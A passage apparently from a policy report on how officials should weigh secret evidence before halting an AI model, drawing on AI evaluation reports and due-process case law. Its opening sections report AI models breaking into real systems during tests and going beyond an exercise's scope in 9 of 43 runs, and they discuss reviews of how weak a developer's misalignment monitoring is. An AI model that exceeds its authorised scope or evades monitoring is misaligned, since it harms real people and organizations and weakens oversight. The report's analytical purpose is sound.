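1. Which version of the model did the testers use? Developers often test several versions before release and change products afterwards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. One involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Before relying on such a case to halt a released model, an official should ask for a retest on the released version.

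2. Which safeguards were on? Testers often switch them off to see what the underlying model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute did this when it tested Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts. A result like that is good evidence about the danger if safeguards fail or someone steals the model. It is much weaker evidence about what an ordinary user can get from Fable 5, which has the safeguards on.

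3. How many times did they try, and how often did it happen? In the British test, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise, in ways that affected real people and organizations, in 9 of 43 runs. That is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. If it had happened in none of the 43, the true rate could still have been as high as 7%. A report that describes one alarming transcript without the number of attempts hardly narrows the range at all.

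4. How did the testers draw the capability out? The official should know what instructions and tools they gave the model, how much expert help it had, and which steps a person did by hand. She should also know what the model had been led to expect. In the four Claude incidents, the testers had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The break-ins were real, yet they are weaker evidence that Claude would attack a system it knew to be real. Mistakes also happen in the other direction, since testers who spend an afternoon on a model may miss something that a determined attacker would find in a month.

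5. What does a comparator test show? The tasks in Anthropic's June retest may have been too easy to tell the models apart. A good comparator test includes some tasks that the weaker models fail. It should also include people working without any AI, because a task that a competent person can finish with a search engine is not much of a threat.

6. Who paid for the finding, and who gains from it? A rival's report needs an independent repeat before anyone relies on it for long. But a finding that hurts the finder's own interests deserves some extra weight. As a major investor in Anthropic, Amazon stood to lose something from a shutdown, though it may have had other interests too.

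The official could answer the first two questions by phoning the testers, but the comparator test may take days. If she has only one evening, she should start with the version and the safeguards, because if either differed from those of the product she is about to stop, the rest of the report might not apply to it.

She should ask the developer the same questions. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three of the four break-ins. It found the fourth in August, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. To its credit, Anthropic itself disclosed the miss. Still, an official who had asked in July whether there were other cases would have been told, honestly but wrongly, that there were none.

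### METR's view of the withheld evidence

The evaluation group METR has had an unusual amount of practice reading material that the public cannot see, mostly because developers keep it confidential. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August of that year, argues among other things that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning by pursuing aims their developer did not intend. It describes how the company monitors its models' work internally, including by scanning records afterwards and blocking some actions. Anthropic also had a fuller internal version of the report.

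In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version convinced them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

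The withheld material changed their view of one safeguard but not their overall verdict. An official who asks a developer for its defence could easily be given only the public report, and may then credit the company with better monitoring than it has. She should ask for the internal version, or at least for a list of what the company removed and which conclusions depend on it.

The review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues call it relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's document. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes after its comments, and none to their conclusions. But a reader who knew only about the veto would have had to wonder whether Anthropic had influenced the review.

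METR had better terms for its next project, a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Anthropic could still redact confidential information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The experts were still left with a lot of uncertainty after weeks of access to the secret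 material, and an official reading a single report overnight should expect to have more.

Since spring, METR has put a redaction statement at the top of some reports. The one in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) said that, except where noted, nothing important to the conclusions had been removed. An official should ask for a similar statement with any edited intelligence report or test summary. The agency would have to add only one sentence, which need not expose a source.

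Summaries can mislead even when every word is accurate. The public version of the August risk report described the speed-up in Anthropic's research as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, but also called a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks had been low but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. When a summary puts a model above or below a threshold, the official should therefore ask for the number and its margin of error.

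A conclusion can be right even when the evidence offered for it is poor. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied on a staff survey, and METR criticized its small sample and its framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. An official who halts a model should document her reasons more carefully than Anthropic did. If her real reason is a second source that never enters the administrative record, a court will review the weaker case.

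### The secrecy heuristic

There is some evidence that marking a document secret makes people think better of it. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on American foreign policy. In the first, people gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. In the second, they rated papers from the State Department and the National Security Council (NSC) higher in quality when the papers were secret. The third repeated the comparison with an NSC paper.

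*Want your report to be read and believed?* (Roggeveen, 2013) describes one of the experiments. Participants read two documents from 1995 about whether the United States should try to stop Belarus from selling fighter jets to Peru. The State Department paper was for intervening and the NSC paper was against. The researchers told some participants that the State paper had been classified and the NSC paper was public, and told others the reverse, so a difference in a document's ratings could not come from its content. On average, people rated the quality of information significantly higher when they thought it was secret. *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, the three researchers' article in The New York Times, reports that both papers were real and that people also thought decisions wiser when the same supporting information was labeled secret.

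The abstract of *The Secrecy Heuristic* gives neither sample sizes nor effect sizes, so it cannot be used to decide how much to discount a secret report. "Significantly" only means that chance is an unlikely explanation, not that the effect is large. There seems to be no direct replication. The closest later studies address different questions. Myrick's *Why So Secretive?* used three survey experiments to study whether the public minds covert operations, and *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) used two to study whether anonymous official disclosures raise support for military force. An official who reads secret papers every day might also be less impressed by a "secret" label than most people are.

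Spies sometimes learn things that newspapers can't, so a reader who knows nothing else about a document could reasonably treat its classification as a weak clue to its quality. But an official who has the source descriptor already knows how the information was obtained and how reliable it is. If she then gives it extra credit for being secret, she is counting the same thing twice. A simple precaution is to have a colleague with the right clearance read a copy without the markings and say how convincing it would be if it had come from a trade magazine.

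### What an answer from the developer is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 AI models come under suspicion and 100 of them are dangerous. A report flags 80% of the dangerous models, which is 80, and 10% of the 900 safe ones, which is 90. The chance that any one of these 170 flagged models is dangerous is therefore 80 out of 170, or 47%. Even a fairly accurate report produces many false alarms here because safe models are nine times as common as dangerous ones.

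Now suppose the developer can reply, and that it explains away 70% of the false alarms and, through luck or clever argument, 5% of the real dangers.

| Stage | Dangerous models | Safe models | Chance of real danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report flags the model | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| The developer's answer fails | 76 | 27 | 74% |
| The developer's answer succeeds | 4 | 63 | 6% |

In ODNI's terms, the official starts with a "roughly even chance" that a model is dangerous and ends with either "likely" or "very unlikely", depending on the developer's answer. If she halted all 170 models without hearing from the developers, 90 of her orders would be mistakes. Hearing them first and sparing those whose answers succeeded would reduce the mistaken orders to 27, but she would also let 4 dangerous models through. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much damage those models could do.

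The same calculation is quicker using the odds form of Bayes' rule. The odds of danger start at 1 to 9. The report is eight times as likely to flag a dangerous model as a safe one (80% against 10%), so the odds become 8 to 9, which is 47%. A second report that was equally accurate and independent of the first would multiply the odds by eight again, raising the chance to 88%. If it only repeated the first, the chance would stay at 47%. The secrecy heuristic would raise the official's estimate by an amount that depends on its strength. For example, if the secret label led her to assume a false-alarm rate of 5% when it was really 10%, she would put the chance at 64%.

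Whether she can afford to wait for the answer depends on the damage per day. Suppose a halt costs the developer and its customers $10 million a day, whether or not the model is dangerous. At a 47% chance of danger, halting is worthwhile if a dangerous model would do more than about $21 million of damage a day. If the developer's answer has failed, the figure drops to about $14 million. If it has succeeded, the figure rises to nearly $170 million. This gives the official four options:

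- Below $14 million a day, she should leave the model on whatever the developer replies.
- Between $14 million and $21 million, she should wait for the answer and halt the model only if it fails.
- Between $21 million and $170 million, she should halt the model first, get the answer quickly, and lift the order if the answer succeeds.
- Above $170 million, she should keep the model off even after a good answer, until someone produces better evidence.

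In this example, once the damage passes $21 million a day, delaying the order costs more than hearing the developer's answer first is worth. That justifies acting before the developer has replied, but the official still has reason to ask for a reply afterward. Suppose the damage would be $50 million a day and an order normally lasts 30 days. If the answer arrives after one day and the official lifts the order in the 67 cases where the answer succeeds, she avoids about $19 billion in losses from unnecessary or premature halts but allows about $6 billion in damage from the 4 dangerous models she lets go. Averaged over all 170 orders, hearing the answer is worth about $80 million per order.

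Daily damage is a poor measure of danger when the harm can't be undone. If a model is about to give someone a recipe for a pathogen, or a developer is about to publish the model's weights, waiting a few hours could do more harm than a month of wrongful suspension. An official who relies on this argument should be able to say what would happen during those hours. The argument is much weaker when the model has been on sale for weeks and the report does not describe anyone about to misuse it.

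The result also depends on how honest and well informed the developer is. A developer with a product to protect may be persuasive. If its answers explained away half of the real dangers as well as 70% of the false alarms, a successful answer would still leave a 39% chance of danger. The official should therefore give most weight to things she can check, such as logs and repeat tests, and little to general assurances.

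A company that has to guess what the report contains might refute only 20% of false alarms. It would usually fail to clear itself even if its model were safe, so a failed answer would raise the chance of danger only from 47% to 51%. The official should check how much of the accusation the company was told before she treats a weak reply as confirmation.

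## Deciding what the developer must be told: the CFIUS cases

A developer can give a useful answer only if the government tells it enough about the accusation. American courts have considered how much is enough in disputes over foreign investment, where much of the evidence is classified. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of federal agencies, chaired by the Treasury Secretary, that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks. A buyer whose deal CFIUS opposes is in much the same position as the developer of a halted model, except that the buyer knows a review is under way.

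### How a CFIUS review runs

A review usually begins when the parties file a notice describing the deal, before or after they complete it. CFIUS can also start one itself. The Director of National Intelligence then has 30 days to analyse the threat. The committee's regulations divide the risk into three parts: threat, which is the buyer's intent and ability to do harm; vulnerability, which is whatever makes the American business open to harm; and consequences, which are the damage that could follow. Evidence about the threat comes mostly from intelligence agencies and is often classified, but the companies can supply much of the evidence about the other two.

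CFIUS has 45 days for this review and, if concerns remain, another 45 for an investigation. It can negotiate or impose conditions to reduce the danger, which it calls mitigation. If no conditions seem good enough, it sends a report to the President, who has 15 days to decide whether to block the deal or undo it. To do either, the President must find credible evidence that the foreign owner might threaten national security and conclude that other laws, apart from emergency economic powers, cannot adequately deal with the problem.

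Courts cannot review those findings or the decision to block a deal. Even without such a bar, a president's order is harder to challenge than a department's. In a law-journal note on CFIUS, Takiguchi (2026) cites legal scholar Kathryn Kovacs for the point that courts review a president's use of statutory powers much less closely than an agency's.

Lawsuits about other parts of the process go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Since 2018, the statute has provided that if the judges need classified or otherwise protected material from the administrative record, the government gives it to them privately, without showing the other side. This is called ex parte, in camera review. BIS's *Judicial review of agency action* sets a similar rule for classified information in export control cases. If Anthropic had sued over the June letter, the Commerce Department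 could therefore have shown the judges evidence that the company's lawyers would never have read.

### Ralls and the Oregon wind farms

The main ruling on what CFIUS must disclose is the D.C. Circuit's *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014). Ralls was an American company owned by two Chinese executives of the Sany group, a Chinese manufacturer. It wanted to build wind farms to demonstrate Sany's turbines to American customers. In March 2012 it bought four small companies that held land rights, permits and electricity contracts for sites in Oregon. One site was inside restricted airspace that the US Navy used for bombing practice and low-level flying, and the other three were within seven miles of it. Ralls moved the first site at the Navy's request, but the new location was still inside the restricted airspace.

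Ralls filed its notice in June, after CFIUS warned that the Defense Department would file one if Ralls did not. The company explained in 25 pages why the purchase was harmless, then answered questions and gave a presentation. On July 25 CFIUS ordered Ralls to stop building, clear the sites within five days and keep away from them. An amended order in August also restricted any sale. CFIUS did not identify the threat or the evidence for it in either order. On September 28 President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the four companies within 90 days, again without disclosing any evidence.

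According to Ralls, dozens if not hundreds of foreign-made, foreign-owned turbines already stood in or near another part of the same airspace. The government's lawyer conceded that other foreign-owned turbines were nearby. If the Navy accepted those turbines, its objection was probably to something particular to Ralls, and the company couldn't address it without knowing what it was.

A district judge dismissed the case, and Ralls appealed. The government argued that Congress had barred courts from hearing any challenge. The appeals judges disagreed, because the statute shields the President's final decision from review but does not mention the procedure that leads to it, and Congress must be very clear if it wants to bar a constitutional claim. Ralls was asking them to decide only whether it should have seen the evidence and had a chance to answer it, not whether its wind farms were dangerous.

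Ralls also had to show that it had lost something the Constitution protects. Its land rights, contracts and permits were property under Oregon law, worth about $6 million. The government replied that Ralls had bought them knowing that the President might undo the deal, and could have asked for approval first. The judges rejected both points because the government cannot remove property's protection by announcing in advance that it might take it, and because CFIUS's own rules let companies file after a purchase. They contrasted Ralls's property with a company's claim on Iranian assets in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), which depended on a licence that the government could revoke at any time. By that reasoning, an AI developer's signed contracts with customers would probably count as property, while an export permission that officials can withdraw at will might not.

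Drawing on its earlier rulings about terrorist designations, the D.C. Circuit held that the government had owed Ralls three things before the President acted:

- notice of the official action;
- access to the unclassified evidence behind it;
- a chance to rebut that evidence.

Meetings and a presentation did not make up for withholding the evidence from Ralls, because the company could not tailor what it said to the government's concerns. Anthropic had the same difficulty in June.

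The judges sent the case back so that Ralls could see the unclassified evidence and reply to it. The government did not have to give Ralls any classified evidence or explain the President's thinking on sensitive questions. Ralls did not win its wind farms back, and the judges said they did not know whether a fair procedure would have changed the President's mind.

The ruling gives less guidance on emergency orders. The closest example in the case was CFIUS's August order, which stopped all work immediately and gave no reasons. The President's order replaced it after 57 days. The judges held that Ralls could still challenge the August order, because such orders always end before the courts can finish reviewing them and CFIUS might well issue another. But they left the lower court to decide whether the order was lawful. The suspension of Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and a developer in Anthropic's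 position could cite the ruling to argue that its case should continue after the order ends, especially if officials have reserved the right to reimpose it.

### What Ralls got in the end

In November 2014 the district court told CFIUS to give Ralls its unclassified information and findings, accept a written rebuttal and send the President an updated recommendation, according to the law firm Wiley's *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*. Ralls received 3,487 pages on November 21 (Mayer Brown's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review* (2014)), almost 26 months after the President's order. A wind farm might still be worth building after that long, but an AI model would probably be obsolete.

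The two sides settled a year later. CFIUS let Ralls sell the four projects to an investor, Xieuxin Tang (Martin 2015, *CFIUS*). fDi Intelligence reported that the terms were not public, that Ralls was welcome to bring further deals to CFIUS, and that the committee had already approved its purchase of wind farms in Colorado and Texas. Those approvals suggest that Chinese ownership alone was not the problem in Oregon. Steptoe's *Ralls and US Government Settle Only CFIUS Suit in History* suggests that each side wanted to avoid risking what it had won. Neither the settlement nor the ruling establishes whether the wind farms were a threat.

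A larger dispute in 2025 also ended in a deal. President Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel that January, and both companies sued, alleging that the review was politically corrupted and denied them due process. President Trump ordered a new review and in June approved the purchase with conditions, before the D.C. Circuit ruled on their claims.

### Two cases decided on public evidence

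Judges have sometimes avoided the problem of secret evidence by deciding a case without it, as the D.C. Circuit did in *China Telecom (Americas) Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2022). The company was the American arm of a Chinese state-owned telephone group, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses telephone networks, had revoked its authority to operate. The FCC gave the company much more warning than Ralls or Anthropic received. Several departments recommended revocation in April 2020, and the FCC asked the company to explain why the FCC should not proceed. The company replied with a 72-page brief and 15 exhibits, and later filed another 62 pages. The FCC did not revoke the licences until November 2021.

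The government had also given the FCC classified evidence from electronic surveillance of the company. China Telecom asked to see it, and a district court refused. The FCC considered the evidence but said it was "not necessary" to the decision. The D.C. Circuit upheld the revocation on the unclassified record alone, which made the dispute over disclosure moot. In a companion ruling the same day, *United States of America v. China Telecom (Americas) Corporation* (2022), the court threw out the district court's refusal without deciding whether it had been right.

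China Telecom had suggested that the secret file might contain something in its favour. The judges read the file in private and found nothing that might clear the company. This was a safeguard, but the judges had to recognise helpful evidence without anyone from the company to point it out. A network engineer might see that a suspicious-looking diversion of traffic was a routine fault. In an AI case, the most helpful detail might be a version number at the top of a transcript, which a judge would have no reason to notice.

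TikTok's case began with CFIUS. In August 2020 President Trump ordered its Chinese parent, ByteDance, to give up the app's American business. The companies sued, the court paused the case, and two years of talks about a security agreement failed. In 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban the app unless ByteDance sold it, and TikTok challenged that law in the D.C. Circuit.

The government filed its main brief in late July. Berman and Rozenshtein (2024) found in *The TikTok Case Will Be Determined by What's Behind the Government's Black Lines* that officials had blacked out nearly half of the brief's national security section, sometimes for several pages in a row. Readers often couldn't tell even what a hidden passage was supposed to prove. TikTok replied that the visible part contained factual mistakes, for example about where its recommendation system ran, and that the hidden part might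 contain more. It asked the judges to appoint a special master, an outside expert who would recommend ways to reduce the unfairness of secret evidence.

The hidden evidence did not decide the TikTok case, although Berman and Rozenshtein had expected it to, as their title suggests. The D.C. Circuit (2024) upheld the law that December, relying only on the public filings, and dismissed the request for a special master as moot. But the judges also let the government file its classified material, so TikTok did not win its argument that the material had no place in the case. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court also upheld the law and noted that it had not used the classified evidence.

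Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result and wrote separately that he was pleased the Court had declined to consider the classified evidence. "Efforts to inject secret evidence into judicial proceedings present obvious constitutional concerns," he wrote. He suggested that Congress or the committee that drafts court rules might look for a way to let parties answer classified evidence. No other justice joined his opinion, so it serves as a warning to the government but is not binding.

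Both companies lost mainly on facts that they did not dispute. China Telecom accepted that the Chinese government ultimately owned it and that it could misroute American traffic. TikTok did not seriously dispute how much data it collected, only how likely China was to demand it. Judges defer heavily to the government on such predictions, and the D.C. Circuit held that the FCC did not have to wait for harm to occur. In *China Unicom (Americas) Ops. v. FCC* (2024), the Ninth Circuit upheld a similar revocation as reasonable and supported by substantial evidence. An AI developer is more likely to contest the central fact, which is what its model did in a test, and public evidence about the company's ownership or size would not settle that.

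### Sorting the file

These courts separated the public evidence from the secret evidence after the government had acted, but an official can do the same before she signs an order. She should sort the file into what she can show the developer, what she can summarise and what must stay secret, and then ask whether the order would stand on what she can show and summarise alone.

She should sort each document passage by passage. American agencies normally mark each paragraph of a classified document with its own level of secrecy, so part of her work is already done. In the TikTok case, the U.S. government (2024) sorted the transcript of a classified congressional hearing this way. Intelligence officials first reviewed it for anything they could release. The government filed the resulting version publicly and planned to give the classified portions to the court alone after a further review.

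Under *Ralls*, the government may withhold classified evidence, but the decision contains no general exception for evidence that is confidential but unclassified. The government would therefore normally have to show the developer a rival's server logs or an employee's tip, or summarise them, unless a specific privilege or law protects them. The government raised executive privilege in *Ralls*, but only at oral argument, and the appeals court did not decide the point.

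The official should write an unclassified summary of any passages she cannot show the developer. If she cannot safely summarize a passage, she can usually still say what it is meant to prove. A description such as "one paragraph about a customer's links to a foreign army" would tell the developer far more than a blacked-out passage, and descriptions of this kind would have addressed one of Berman and Rozenshtein's complaints about the TikTok brief.

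An official who has read the secret part of the file is a poor judge of whether the rest is enough to justify the order, because she can't forget what she read. A colleague who hasn't read the secret part should decide. If he would issue the order based on the rest of the file, she can rely on that evidence alone. If he would not, she can look for more evidence that she can disclose, or issue a narrower order that the disclosable evidence supports. If she still wants the full order, she should record that it depends on evidence the developer cannot answer and arrange for someone else with clearance to test that evidence.

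### When the real reason is secret

The weakness of this method is that the disclosed part may not contain the real reason, and *Ralls* may make this more likely. The law firm Akin Gump warned in *Court Orders CFIUS to Increase Transparency but Rejects Review of Presidential Determination* that the ruling gave CFIUS an incentive to rely on classified information. Officials who have to disclose only unclassified material can avoid a rebuttal by putting their best evidence in classified documents.

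Under Executive Order 14409, the government's tests of AI systems' cyber abilities are classified, while a civilian laboratory could run a similar test without classifying it. The developer's right to see the result could then depend on which agency ran the test. The 2009 executive order on classification forbids officials to classify information to hide a mistake, but a developer that cannot read the classified document will struggle to show that officials broke this rule.

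Officials can also act on a secret reason and defend the order with a public one. The FCC may have been right that the surveillance evidence was unnecessary, but it had considered that evidence before it decided, so nobody can check whether it would have decided the same way without it. Courts sometimes reject a false explanation. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because it seemed contrived. It is much harder to detect when a public reason is true but was not the main one.

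An official can check whether her order depends on a secret reason by asking whether she would lift it if the developer disproved everything she had disclosed. She should write down her answer before the developer replies. If the answer is no, a secret reason is keeping the order in force, and the developer's reply cannot correct a mistake in that reason.

Suppose the 3,487 pages were all about turbines getting in the way of Navy aircraft, and Ralls had proved that the turbines would not. If CFIUS had still opposed the deal because of an intelligence report about Sany, the government would have met every requirement in *Ralls* and left the decisive evidence untested. The official's colleague would not have noticed, because the evidence about aircraft could have been enough to persuade him. So the order has to pass both checks. The disclosed evidence must be strong enough to support the order,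 and the order must not stand if that evidence is refuted.

### Sorting an AI evaluation file

In the water-pump case, the official might sort her report like this:

| Item | Decision | What the company receives |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, test dates and safeguard settings | Show | Everything |
| Number of attempts and successes | Show | Everything |
| The model's answers, including the pump code | Show, with limits | A few named engineers read them in a secure room |
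| Test questions that officials want to reuse | Summarise | The type of task, its difficulty and one retired question |
| Content of the intercepted message | Summarise | A statement that a hostile group plans to use the model against pumps |
| Sender, date and channel of the message | Keep secret | A note that officials have withheld these details |
| Name of the engineer who raised the alarm | Keep secret | The substance of the warning, if it would not identify the engineer |

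The company could use the items she can show in full to check whether the testers had used an out-of-date copy of the model, and the code to check whether the attack fails on newer pumps. It would not need the intercepted message or the engineer's name to find either mistake.

Whether the order stands depends on the test results. If the released model, with its safeguards on, produced code that disabled a current pump in 30 of 40 attempts, the official's colleague could support a halt without knowing about the message. If the code worked in only 2 of 40, he might prefer an order to block requests about pump controllers. Suppose the official wants a full halt anyway, because the message mentions an attack this weekend. If many people might know the timing, she could disclose it and limit the order to a few days. If only the sender could have known it, she would have to withhold it, and the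 full halt would depend on secret evidence.

The way CFIUS divides risk into three parts helps to predict where the sorting will work. A test of a model's capabilities is mostly evidence of vulnerability, and officials can usually show the developer most of it because it concerns the developer's own product. In June, Lutnick said he feared that foreign military intelligence would use Anthropic's models. That is a claim about threat, and officials could probably have shown Anthropic much less of any evidence for it. But a customer's name alone could have been more useful to the company than thousands of pages of public documents, because it could have searched that customer's logs the same day.

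## Giving reasons after immediate action: sanctions and blacklists

CFIUS usually tells a buyer that it has doubts about a deal, but the target of a financial sanction may find out when its bank refuses a payment. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the country's main sanctions list. Once OFAC adds a name, American banks must freeze the target's money, and Americans need permission to do business with the target. OFAC can also freeze assets while it is still investigating.

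Officials freeze accounts without warning because money is easy to move. If a charity heard on Monday that OFAC would freeze its account on Friday, it could wire the balance abroad on Tuesday. The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing* (1974), where officials had seized a yacht without first telling its owner. The Court agreed that with a warning, someone could have sailed the yacht away, hidden it or destroyed it.

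The target can ask OFAC afterwards to take it off the list. According to *The Judiciary Strikes Back*, a law-journal article on these powers, the target may send evidence and arguments with a written request, and may ask for a hearing, which OFAC does not have to grant. It can argue that OFAC got the facts wrong or that the facts have changed, for example because a director with suspicious ties has resigned. The target has to know why OFAC listed it to make either argument well.

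### What a warning would let a developer do

A developer can copy a model's weights much faster than a charity can empty a bank account. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which an ordinary 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send abroad in about 13 minutes. If officials fear that a developer will pass the weights to a foreign partner or publish them, even an hour's notice could defeat the order.

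But switching off the public service would not prevent that, because the weights would still be on the company's disks. Officials with this worry need an order to keep the weights where they are, which would be a small burden on an honest developer while it argued about the rest. The computers that run the public service will still be there after a hearing.

| What officials fear | Could a warning make it worse? | What they could order at once |
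|---|---|---|
| The developer sends the weights abroad or publishes them | Yes, within minutes | A ban on moving or publishing the weights |
| The developer deletes logs that show misuse | Yes | An order to preserve the logs |
| Customers rush to extract dangerous answers before the shutdown | Only if the news gets out | Limits on risky requests, with a private warning to the developer |
| Users go on misusing the public service | No, but delay may cause harm | A short suspension, if the danger is urgent |
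| People go on using copies they have already downloaded | No | Nothing that depends on surprise |

So the usual reason for secrecy before a sanction supports a few narrow orders about weights and logs. It does little to justify suddenly halting a chatbot. To justify that, the government would have to show that the danger was urgent. In June, by Anthropic's account, officials phoned the company more than four hours before the Commerce Department's letter arrived. They can't have been relying much on surprise, and they could have described the evidence during the call.

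### Terrorist designations

The rule that the D.C. Circuit applied to the Oregon wind farms in *Ralls* came from its earlier cases on terrorist groups. In 1999 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright relisted the People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition group, as a foreign terrorist organization. She also listed the National Council of Resistance of Iran, which she considered the same group under another name. Neither organization saw the evidence or could comment on it beforehand. The statute also let her rely on classified material that only the judges would see.

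Sentelle (2001), writing for the court in *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State*, separated two questions the government had blurred: what the groups should learn and when. He accepted that the government could withhold all the classified information, but that secrecy did not explain why the groups had to wait until after the designation to see the unclassified items.

Sentelle drafted a sample notice in which the Secretary tells a group that she is considering designating it and will use classified information as well as the record summarized in the notice. It also tells the group that it may send evidence in reply. He could not see how sending this would damage foreign policy. The Secretary could delay notice only by showing a "particularized need" in the case at hand.

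The groups had these rights only because they had property or a presence in the United States. The Council had an office in Washington's National Press Building and claimed an interest in a small bank account. Two years earlier, the same court had rejected the Mojahedin's claim because it had shown neither. A foreign AI laboratory whose only tie to the country is that Americans can download its weights might fail for the same reason.

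The judges left the designations in force while the State Department heard the groups' answers. The Mojahedin stayed on the list for another eleven years. The D.C. Circuit (2003) rejected its later petitions, after the group had admitted attacks on government targets in Iran. In 2010 the court found that the department had again denied the group a chance to rebut the unclassified evidence, and in 2012 Secretary Hillary Clinton removed the group from the list. The group said that it had given up violence in 2001, so its removal does not show that the original designation was a mistake.

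OFAC froze the assets of KindHearts, a charity in Toledo, Ohio, in February 2006 while it investigated whether the charity supported Hamas. KindHearts never received a final designation. The investigation was still open, with about $1 million frozen, when a federal judge intervened, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Judge Says Shuttered Charity Must Be Given Due Process*. The judge held in August 2009 that OFAC should have obtained a warrant, told the charity the basis for the freeze and given it a real chance to answer, as the charity's lawyers recount in the ACLU's *KindHearts for Charitable Humanitarian Development, Inc. v. Geithner et al*.

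In *KindHearts for Charitable Humanitarian Development, Inc. v. Geithner* (2010), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio decided on remedies for the freeze of the charity's assets. The government had to show probable cause after the fact and disclose its reasons. It also had to declassify or summarize the classified evidence where it could. If that was not enough, it had to let the charity's lawyers read the evidence once they had security clearance. The two sides settled in November 2011, more than five years after the freeze.

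### How Al Haramain won the argument and lost the case

In February 2004, OFAC froze the assets of the Oregon branch of Al Haramain, a Saudi charity. It designated the branch that September and confirmed the designation in 2008. OFAC had three reasons but gave the branch timely notice of only one. The branch had to guess at the others, much as Anthropic had to guess at the evidence behind the June letter.

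In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation, Inc. v. US Department of Treasury* (2011, amended 2012), the Ninth Circuit held that OFAC had violated due process in two ways. The agency had not given adequate notice of its reasons, and it had done nothing to reduce the unfairness of using classified evidence. It could have written an unclassified summary or let a cleared lawyer read the material. The court thought a summary would impose little burden, since a properly written one contains nothing classified.

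This duty has limits. The Ninth Circuit accepted that any useful summary would sometimes reveal a classified subject, and that the government may have good reason to withhold a document even from a lawyer with clearance. Officials therefore have to consider summaries and cleared lawyers case by case and use them where they can. The judge in the KindHearts case had ordered much the same.

Al Haramain still lost its challenge to the designation, which mattered most to it. The judges found enough evidence for two of the three reasons, as Georgetown Law's *al-Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Dep't of Treasury* summarizes: a man already on the sanctions list controlled the charity, and the charity supported listed people as a branch of the Saudi organization. The judges called both violations harmless because they were confident that better notice would not have changed OFAC's decision. The charity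 did win a ruling that the freeze was a seizure under the Fourth Amendment, according to the Charity & Security Network.

The harmless error test is hard for a party that cannot see the evidence, because the party must say what it would have answered to show that its answer would have mattered. In this case, the two reasons depended largely on who ran the charity and how it was connected to the Saudi organization, and the charity knew those facts as well as OFAC did. If the reason had been an intercepted message that the charity's lawyers had not seen, they could not have told the court what was wrong with it.

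A later case involving the same charity shows that a summary can mislead. A jury convicted the charity's head, Pete Seda, on tax charges, but in *United States v. Sedaghaty* (2013) the Ninth Circuit threw out the conviction, partly because of an unclassified summary that the government had given the defence. The judges compared the summary with the classified original and found that it omitted facts that helped Seda and slanted the rest. His lawyers could not have discovered this, because they had only the summary. Someone who has read the original needs to check any summary that an AI developer receives, preferably someone who did not write the summary.

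### Hesai and DJI

In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit decided two cases about the same blacklist. Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law requires the Defense Department to publish an annual list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. The department may not buy from listed companies, and they are also barred from receiving some other federal money.

Hesai makes laser sensors that help cars detect their surroundings. The Pentagon blacklisted it without warning in January 2024, and Hesai sued. That October, the Pentagon removed Hesai from the list and put it back a few hours later on new grounds, the company's lawyer told Todd (2026) in *Litigators of the Week*. Hesai saw the evidence only after the second decision was final.

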